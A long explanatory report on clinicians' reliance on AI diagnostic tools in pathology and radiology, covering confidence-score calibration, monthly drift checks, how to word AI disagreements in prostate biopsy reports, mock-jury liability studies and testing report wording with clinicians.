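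Clinicians vary widely in how much they follow AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had made a mistake switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). An understated confidence score can do little further harm to clinicians like these, because they already reject most of the useful advice. But in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less.

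Other signs of authority, such as citations, may have the same effect as an inflated confidence score. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with a language model's help. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice more often (77%, against 34% without one), but those who had been right resisted incorrect advice far less often (35% against 92%).

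A program's early accuracy may make its later errors more dangerous. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The suggested category was always right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. If a program's scores were sound when the laboratory installed it and later went wrong, pathologists would already have learned to trust it in the same way.

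### Language models that state their confidence in words

Language models often overstate their confidence from the start. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested two small vision-language models on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. One, MedGemma-4B, had an average expected calibration error of 0.416. On the hardest set, it was right 24% of the time with a calibration error of 0.656, which implies an average stated confidence close to 90% if it was overconfident throughout.

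They then retrained the models to state better confidence:

1. The model answers each training question ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target for its confidence. Seven correct answers give a target of 70%.
2. The researchers repeat this with the image blacked out, with the answer options changed, and with both.
3. The model learns to state a confidence close to the target in each version. If its accuracy falls when the image disappears, its confidence should fall by the same amount.
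4. A further part of the training discourages extreme scores, and another keeps the answers close to the original model's.

The table shows MedGemma before and after retraining. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA, also used for training | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
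| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA, the hardest | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

The average calibration error fell substantially, to 0.155. But on the hardest questions the model only became less confident about everything, and its confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.51). On its training set, confidence separated them very well but matched the true success rate slightly less closely than before.

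Off-the-shelf general-purpose models have a similar weakness on photographs of skin conditions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4o-mini with dermatologists who assessed the same cases. The models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was 4.1–4.2 out of 5, and it correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.18 for Claude, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini). A clinic that sent cases to a specialist only when the model's confidence was low would therefore miss many of the cases that specialists find doubtful, and the paper advises against relying on this rule. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that language models also stay highly confident when clinical details are incomplete.

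Showing people a model's uncertainty may not help them much. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. A single uncertainty score for the model's whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more often. Shading the individual uncertain words made them agree more often. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. A laboratory that uses a language model to draft reports should delete phrases such as "90% sure" unless the laboratory has checked them on its own cases.

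### How a sound score goes wrong

Scanners are the best-documented cause of wrong confidence scores. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*, Allerton (2026) writes that many hospitals use AI without confirming that anyone has validated it for their scanner. New recommendations from the Digital Pathology Association, whose lead author she interviews, call for laboratories to validate the scanner and the program separately, so that they can tell which caused a problem. For a new scanner, the recommendations accept a concordance study, which checks that the program performs consistently on both machines, instead of a full revalidation. The laboratory should compare scores as well as diagnoses in such a study, because a slide's displayed confidence could fall from 0.97 to 0.81 while the program still calls it "suspicious".

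A new batch of stain can have a similar effect because it changes the colours. To check for this, the laboratory can keep a few tissue blocks, stain fresh sections from them with the old and new batches, and compare the scores.

Changes in the mix of patients are harder to spot because the program and the images stay the same. If a hospital stops taking biopsies from men with a reassuring MRI scan, cancer becomes more common among the remaining biopsies, and a cancer score that used to be right will tend to be too low.

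A software update can change every score. Before switching to a new version, even one the vendor describes as a minor update, the laboratory needs to run it on a fixed set of past cases with reliable diagnoses and compare the results with the old version's. It should never combine scores from two versions in one calibration check.

A good average can hide two other problems from the first day of use. One is a diagnosis that was absent from the training slides. If a program trained only on benign tissue and ordinary prostate cancer is given a lymphoma once a year, a single high-confidence error will not noticeably change the monthly figures, so someone has to review each high-scoring wrong answer individually. The other is a subgroup, such as small biopsies or one hospital's patients, in which the score is much less reliable than it is overall.

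### A monthly check

The following procedure would catch most of these problems. Its numbers are suggestions, and the laboratory's director should decide the final values before the display goes live.

1. Take a random sample of the month's cases from each confidence band, for example 90–97%, and ask a pathologist who has not seen the AI output to diagnose them.
2. For each band, compare the average displayed confidence with the proportion the program got right, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for that proportion.
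3. Count how often the program flags a case and how often pathologists override it. These counts need no reference diagnosis, so they can give the earliest warning. If flags jump from 36 to 60 in 300 cases in the month after a stain change, chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. Every three months, repeat the second step by scanner, specimen type, referring hospital and patient group.
5. Review every wrong answer in the highest band.
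6. Withdraw the score from a band if the whole interval lies more than two percentage points above or below the displayed confidence.

A falling override rate may mean that the program has improved or that pathologists have stopped checking it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call for follow-up of young pathologists in particular, and a laboratory could compare this group's override rates with those of senior pathologists on similar cases.

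The two-point margin reduces false alarms. A laboratory that checks five bands every month makes 60 comparisons a year. Even if every score is perfectly calibrated, about three of the 60 intervals will miss the true value by chance.

Suppose that the program marked 200 sampled cases 95%, and 176 prove correct. That is 88%, with 24 errors where the display implied ten. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 83% to 92%. Its upper end is below 93%, so the laboratory withdraws the score. If the display were right, 24 or more errors would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such samples. (This assumes one case per patient.)

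A smaller sample might have been inconclusive. If 44 of 50 cases had been correct, the proportion would again be 88%, but the interval would run from 76% to 94%. The laboratory would keep the display for now, sample more cases the next month and combine the results.

The laboratory should then look for the cause. Suppose 50 of the 200 cases came from a new scanner and the program was right on 36 of them (72%), compared with 140 of the 150 from the old one (93%). The interval for the old scanner is 88–96%, which includes the displayed 95%. The laboratory could restore the score for the old scanner after checking more cases, but it should leave it off for the new one until it has recalibrated the program and tested it on different slides. It should also recheck earlier cases from the new scanner in which the pathologist agreed with a high-scoring answer, because some of those reports may be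 wrong.

The laboratory can keep displaying the program's diagnosis while the confidence score is switched off, if the diagnosis is still accurate enough. It is doubtful that 72% is accurate enough, so the laboratory may have to switch off the whole program for that scanner.

### When the signed report is the answer key

A laboratory that saves time by checking the program against its existing signed reports may miss some of the program's mistakes. If the pathologist saw the AI output before signing, the report may contain the same mistakes.

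In the example above, the program was wrong on 24 of 200 cases. If pathologists accepted half of those wrong answers and corrected the rest, the signed reports would agree with the program in 188 cases. The program's apparent accuracy would be 94%, with an interval from 90% to 97%, and the display would pass. Greater over-reliance on the program would raise its apparent accuracy further. If pathologists accepted 18 of the 24 errors, it would rise to 97%.

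Baltay and colleagues found a related problem with a program trained on the same public labels that researchers would normally use to judge its users. Fifty-one high-school students classified 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without the program. Judged by the public labels, the program raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of one radiologist and two residents considered 23 of the images too borderline to classify, and on the other 27 the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The smaller number of images explains part of the loss of significance, and the panel's members often disagreed with each other before they conferred. The study shows that the measured benefit of an AI can depend on who labeled the test images, but it does not show which set of labels was right.

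In a second-read workflow, the laboratory can check the program against the diagnosis the pathologist locked before she opened the AI output. This removes most of the AI's influence, but when she is wrong and the program is right, the program is marked wrong. Adjudicating their disagreements can correct those mistakes, but it misses cases where both gave the same wrong answer. To find these, a second pathologist has to read a random sample of the agreements without knowing either answer. Of the 188 agreements in the example, 12 were wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain about three wrong agreements.

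Surgery provides a better reference for grade because the pathologist can examine the whole prostate. But the men who have surgery are a selected group. If the program and the pathologist both grade a Grade Group 3 tumour as Grade Group 2 and the man chooses surveillance, there will be no surgical specimen to check, and the mistake may go unnoticed until his next biopsy.

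## Deciding what to tell the treating clinician, and testing the wording

A laboratory that trusts its scores and has a procedure for settling disagreements still has to decide what to print. The table gives invented wording for six broad options, using a tumour near the border between Grade Groups 2 and 3 that the pathologist grades 2 and the program grades 3.

| Option | Example | What the urologist could do differently | Likely misreading |
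|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | "Grade Group 2" | Nothing | The grade is clear-cut |
| Notice of AI use | "The pathologist used AI software" | Ask the laboratory what the software found | The software confirmed the grade |
| Confidence category | "AI confidence: low" | Telephone the laboratory | The pathologist is unsure, or the cancer is low-grade |
| Number | "AI score 0.64" | Weigh it against the PSA level and MRI, if it is calibrated | The reported grade has a 64% chance of being right |
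| Explicit dissent | "AI result: Grade Group 3" | Ask for another opinion | He can choose between the two grades |
| Pathologist's own statement of doubt | "Grade Group 2, close to the border with 3" | Raise the grade at the team meeting, or repeat the biopsy sooner | More or less doubt than the pathologist meant |

### The case for and against each option

Leaving AI out of the report is defensible when the pathologist has no remaining doubt, because she made the diagnosis and is responsible for it, and the urologist can't act on knowing that she used AI. If she does have doubts, leaving it out will lead him to read a close call as a firm diagnosis.

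Telling clinicians that AI was used is honest and makes it easier to trace patients if the software later proves faulty, but it probably won't change decisions. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung scan and randomly gave them one of four versions of the result. When the report contained only a radiologist's opinion, 63.0% chose the follow-up the radiologist recommended. When it added that an AI program agreed, 63.3% did.

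A confidence category is quick to read, and it could work if the laboratory and its clinicians had agreed how to respond to each category. Without such an agreement, a urologist who reads "low" has reason to worry but doesn't know which part of the result is uncertain.

A calibrated number is less vague than words, and the urologist can combine it with other findings. But it is the program's estimate from before anyone checked it. Suppose a program gives a small focus a 64% chance of being cancer, and the pathologist orders a stain. If the result is ten times as common in cancer as in benign tissue, the odds of cancer rise from 1.8:1 to about 18:1, or a 95% chance. A report that still gives 64% is out of date because it leaves out the stain result.

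The best argument for an explicit dissent is that it gives the patient some protection when a pathologist wrongly dismisses a correct flag. However, only 8–27% of flags were right in the earlier examples of biopsies that a pathologist had called benign. If the urologist repeated the biopsy after every such flag, between four and 12 men would have a repeat biopsy for each cancer, and it could still miss the cancer. A second pathologist can instead check the flag on the slide the laboratory already has.

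Dissents would also be very common. Under the rules of Articulate Pro, 37% of reports would have carried one, although adjudication changed only 5.4%.

Readers may also give a dissenting opinion more weight when it is the more alarming one. In one of Madanay's versions, the radiologist estimated the risk of cancer at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months, while the AI estimated it at 5–15% and recommended further tests immediately. Only 47.9% of participants followed the radiologist. When the radiologist gave the more alarming opinion, 64.5% followed the radiologist, about the same as with no AI. The participants were members of the public, so urologists may react differently.

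A statement of doubt in the pathologist's own words can take account of the slide, the stain, the second opinion and the AI together. Cancer genetics laboratories have a similar rule for classifying gene variants. According to İlgen and colleagues, they count a computer prediction only as supporting evidence, and they need validated experiments before they call functional evidence strong. Clinicians interpret phrases of doubt very differently, however, so the statement has to explain the doubt instead of relying on "suspicious for" or "favour". The statement also leaves out any AI flag the pathologist has wrongly dismissed, so the second opinion has to come before sign-out.

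### Resolved and unresolved disagreements

If a stain or a second opinion has settled the matter, the report should give the final diagnosis and leave the disagreement in the laboratory's log. There are two exceptions:

- The urologist has already seen the earlier answer, for example in a preliminary report or an AI result that reached the health record automatically. The new report then has to explain what changed and why.
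- The pathologists agree on a grade, but the tumour is still close to a border that matters for treatment. That is a fact about the tumour, and it would be worth reporting if the laboratory had no AI.

The report should include any unresolved disagreement and explain what is still in doubt and what could settle it. A disagreement may remain unresolved because the pathologists still differ after looking at the slides together, or because the tissue containing a tiny focus ran out before anyone could stain it. If two pathologists agree after a proper check and only the program's result differs, the laboratory can treat the matter as resolved. If it reported these disagreements too, a program that habitually overgrades would lead to warnings on a large share of reports.

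### What mock juries make of a disagreement

Some pathologists may prefer to say nothing about disagreements with the AI because they fear being sued. The best evidence on this comes from radiology, where Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues ask members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. All were eligible for jury duty, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025). One case concerned a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

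| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

When the radiologist missed the bleed, the defence was hurt far more if the AI had found it than it was helped if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rates. In an interview, AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said the error rates also had this effect when the radiologist had wrongly disagreed with the AI. He suspects that people expect too much of AI until they see how often it is wrong.

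Which error rate a jury hears could matter a great deal to a pathologist. The program in Articulate Pro was right in 93–95% of all the cases it flagged, but in perhaps only 8% of those the pathologist had called benign. A jury that heard only the first figure might think it reckless to dismiss a flag, although the second figure applies to disputed flags. A laboratory can calculate the second figure only if it logs disagreements.

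Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, that varied the radiologist's workflow. The 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the result.

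In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had done a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had done two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 33 percentage points. A pathologist who locks her diagnosis before opening the AI output may therefore also be easier to defend. The drawback, Bernstein told AJMC, is a longer reading time.

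These experiments are a rough guide to real courts. The participants read a summary and answered without hearing experts or discussing the case, and AJMC (2026) notes that their views may not match real legal outcomes. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State. In England, a judge sits without a jury in almost all clinical negligence claims that go to trial. The invented cases do resemble real lawsuits in one important way, because jurors in both see a disagreement that ended in harm but not the many flags that a doctor was right to dismiss.

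### What a stored AI output could mean in court

*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. A pathology laboratory's discordance log is also such a record. Whether a patient's lawyers can obtain it depends on local disclosure and retention rules, so the laboratory should take legal advice before setting up the log.

A stored AI output could help either side in a lawsuit. A flag on its own looks like a warning that the pathologist ignored. If the file also contains her locked diagnosis, a stain that showed benign glands and her written reason for rejecting the flag, it shows that she took the warning seriously. No mock-jury experiment seems to have tested such a file, but mock jurors' more lenient view of the radiologist who read twice suggests that evidence of an independent opinion helps the defendant.

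Storing the AI's output can also change the diagnosis. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes a study in which radiologists who expected the AI's reading to stay in the patient's file agreed with it more often, missed more cancers and raised more false alarms. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the worry that "it doesn't matter if you were right 100 times in disagreeing with the AI" because the one time you were wrong is in the file.

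Deleting the output would remove that pressure, but the laboratory would lose its log and could no longer find the affected patients if a software version proved faulty. Keeping the output together with the pathologist's reasons makes more sense. Managers can also tell her that they expect her to reject many flags.

### Whether liability justifies silence

Leaving a disagreement with the AI out of the report may not protect the pathologist, because the report often isn't the only evidence of it. The argument for leaving it out is that jurors punish doctors who disagreed with a correct program, and that mentioning the disagreement gives the patient's lawyers evidence. The experiments support the claim about jurors, but the participants learned what the AI had found without seeing any report, and a real court might learn it from the archive.

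If the laboratory knew that a grade was in doubt but didn't tell the urologist before treatment was planned, the patient could blame the laboratory for the missing warning as well as for the grade. Nobody appears to have tested how jurors would judge that.

The evidence against flagging a disagreement without explaining it is better. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* summarises a survey in which Pesapane and colleagues randomly assigned 600 women at two centres in Milan to imagine receiving one of four mammogram reports. When the report gave a dissenting AI result without explanation, trust in the radiologist fell from 90.1 to 73.0 out of 100. Anxiety rose from 16% to 58%, requests for a second opinion from 8.7% to 50%, and the share who would consider legal action from 38.7% to 60.7%. With an explanatory note, anxiety was 25.3%, trust largely held up, and fewer women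 considered a second opinion or legal action.

Well over a third of the women considered legal action even without a dissent, so their answers probably overstate how many would sue. Comparing the two dissenting reports is more informative, because they differed only in the note.

A bare flag might also make the urologist worry about being sued. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected AI advice on treatment. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow such advice, even when it is unusual, are probably safer from lawsuits than many assume. A urologist who reads "AI result: Grade Group 4" could decide that heavier treatment would protect him legally. Baird describes similar pressure on radiologists in Penn State's account,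 and says that it leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

Naming the program is also unlikely to shift the blame to its developer. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an older article on the UK and Ireland, found that courts were reluctant to hold developers liable. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* says it is still difficult to establish who is responsible when several people contribute to a diagnosis.

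Fear of lawsuits is therefore a good reason to avoid bare flags, lock the first diagnosis and record why the pathologist rejected a flag, but not a good reason to hide a doubt that remains at sign-out.

### One case in three versions

In one of the Articulate Pro cases, the pathologist gave a tumour Grade Group 2, the program gave 4 and a second pathologist gave 3, which became the final grade. In the three example reports below, everything except the grades is invented.

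A bare flag:

> Prostatic adenocarcinoma, Grade Group 3.
> AI discordance: yes.

The urologist cannot tell whether the program's grade was higher or lower, or whether anyone has looked into the difference, so he can only ignore the second line or call to ask.

A numerical version:

> Prostatic adenocarcinoma, Grade Group 3.
> AI result: Grade Group 4. AI confidence: 0.64.

This seems more informative, but he may conclude that the patient has a 64% chance of Grade Group 4, a grade that neither pathologist gave. He still does not know that the pathologists disagreed over whether it was Grade Group 2 or 3, which matters more for surveillance.

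A version that explains the doubt:

> Diagnosis: prostatic adenocarcinoma, Gleason score 4 + 3 = 7 (Grade Group 3).
>
> Certainty: this is definitely cancer, but the grade is borderline. Patterns 3 and 4 take up almost equal shares of the tumour. One pathologist graded it Grade Group 2 and another Grade Group 3, but they agreed on Grade Group 3 after reviewing it together.
>
> Treatment: Grade Group 3 usually rules out active surveillance, but Grade Group 2 may not. If the patient would prefer surveillance, we suggest discussing the grade at the team meeting before he decides.
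>
> Questions: Dr A. Example, extension 1234, weekdays 9 to 5.

If the pathologists had not agreed, the second paragraph could end: "They still disagree, and a specialist at another hospital is reviewing the slides. Please wait for that opinion before deciding on surveillance."

The last version leaves out the program's grade because both pathologists had rejected it. A laboratory that wants to mention the program could add "AI software prompted the second opinion." In the paragraph on treatment, the pathologist asks for a discussion instead of recommending a treatment because they may not know the PSA level or the scan results.

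Some features of this version have evidence behind them, though none of it comes from urologists reading about AI:

- **The reason for the doubt.** The Milan survey supports an explanation, but it measured patients' reactions and not what they understood.
- **Plain wording.** In the randomised study that Mirza describes, far more adults understood a prostate report written for patients than a standard one.
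- **The consequence for treatment.** Support comes from Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, who showed hospital staff how uncertain a staffing forecast was. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. The paper recommends putting a suggested action beside the uncertainty, but did not test this.
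- **Whom to call.** Clinicians in an American survey preferred to clear up doubtful diagnoses in conversation. That is a preference, and it does not prove that calls improve treatment.

The decision to print one final grade and no AI score is based on reasoning alone. The explanation also makes the report much longer, and a busy reader may stop after the first line.

### A test before release

General advice on designing AI displays cannot replace testing the wording of a report. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice on 43 papers about systems that health professionals use on screen, whereas a urologist reads a written report. Only eight of the papers involved diagnosis by pathologists.

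A laboratory can begin by asking ten clinicians to read the new wording aloud and explain what it means. If one reader in five would misunderstand it in a particular way, ten readers have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. After correcting the wording, the laboratory can run a randomised test:

1. Choose about a dozen past cases with a reliable final diagnosis, for example from men who later had surgery. Include resolved and unresolved disagreements, and AI outputs that proved right and wrong.
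2. Write each case in several versions: the current report, the proposed wording and perhaps one with a number.
3. Randomly assign urologists, oncologists and other recipients to one version, and give each person that version throughout. Someone who sees two versions may guess what the test is about.
4. For each case, ask for the final grade, the number of men out of 100 with this report who would prove to have Grade Group 3 or higher, and the treatment they would offer. Let them choose to telephone the laboratory before they decide.
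5. Compare the answers with a key that a panel of urologists and pathologists agreed beforehand.
6. Apply a pass mark that the laboratory wrote down before it saw any results.

The panel should judge each treatment by what the clinician could have learned from the report and a phone call. A urologist who followed a firm grade that later proved wrong has not misread the report.

The test needs both correct and incorrect AI outputs, because a version that makes clinicians follow the AI will look good if the AI is always right. The results for each should be kept separate, since the mix in the test may not match the mix in practice. Suppose a version improves decisions by 10 percentage points when the AI disagrees with the pathologist and is right, and worsens them by 5 when it disagrees and is wrong. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 2.5 points. If the AI is right in only one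 in five disagreements in practice, the same version worsens decisions by an average of 2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2).

For the probability question, the laboratory can compare urologists' answers with how often the grade held in its past cases with similar doubt. If the grade held in 70% of those cases, answers of 40% and 100% would average to the correct figure even though both are far from it. The laboratory should therefore count how many answers are far from the true figure, as well as calculating the average.

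Calls from clinicians are welcome when a disagreement is unresolved but waste time when it is settled. If a laboratory issued 1,000 prostate reports a year, flagged 37% of them, and one flag in five prompted a call, it would receive 74 calls. If it described only unresolved doubts, in perhaps 20 reports, and half of those prompted a call, it would receive ten.

A pass mark could look like this, with values for the laboratory's director to adjust:

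- At least 90% of clinicians identify the final grade, and the whole 95% confidence interval is above 90%.
- In unresolved cases, clinicians choose an acceptable plan more often than with the current report.
- When the AI is wrong, they choose an acceptable plan at least as often as with the current report, within a small margin fixed in advance.
- At least 80% of the probability answers are within 20 points of the laboratory's own figure.
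- The expected number of calls is one the pathologists can answer.

Small tests are rarely conclusive. If 19 of 20 clinicians identify the grade, the confidence interval runs from 76% to 99%, and the wording fails the first criterion. If 190 of 200 do, the interval runs from 91% to 97%, and the wording passes. Detecting a 15-point change in treatment choices, as in Madanay's experiment, would take about 170 clinicians per version if each judged one case. Giving each clinician several cases would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Few hospitals have that many urologists, so laboratories would do better to run a test together.

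The laboratory should also keep the results of participants who rush through the test. Madanay excluded 222 of 1,828 participants for finishing in three minutes or less, which is sensible in a paid online survey. But clinicians skim reports, and excluding participants who skim would make a long version look better than it is.

### Why satisfaction and self-confidence are poor endpoints

Asking clinicians whether they like the new wording and feel confident using it would be much quicker than testing it, but the nurse-scheduling study shows that such questions can miss problems. Rollwagen and colleagues tested their program with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or their assistants. Everyone used three displays: a line that forecast staffing needs, the same line with a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain, and the line and band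 with a record of earlier forecasts.

With each display, participants answered three questions, such as which days needed a change of staffing, and then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The accuracy figures below are F1 scores averaged over the three questions. F1 is lower when participants miss days or choose wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Display | Accuracy | Self-confidence |
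|---|---|---|
| Forecast line | 0.81 | 5.00 |
| Line and uncertainty band | 0.79 | 3.94 |
| Line, band and past record | 0.80 | 4.44 |

Adding the band lowered confidence by about a point (p = 0.006) and hardly changed accuracy. Confidence was not significantly related to how well people did (p = 0.23), but a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate link.

The band confused participants. When they had to pick the most or least certain days, their average accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.50. Many chose the day when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest, and some still did so after reading a note explaining the band. Questionnaires on user experience and trust showed no significant difference between the displays, so a hospital that relied on them would not have discovered that its staff were misreading the band.

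The second part of the study had a similar result. Participants mostly welcomed short explanations of the program's suggested shift changes, and several said the explanations made them more willing to accept the advice. On average, they accepted 4.50 of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without.

A fall in confidence is not necessarily bad either. The forecasts were uncertain, so someone who understood the band had good reason to feel less sure. Similarly, a urologist who learns that a grade is borderline should be less certain of it than one who reads only "Grade Group 3". A wording that leaves every reader confident may have obscured the uncertainty. Confidence is worth measuring only alongside a question with a right answer, so that the laboratory can count the clinicians who are confident but wrong.
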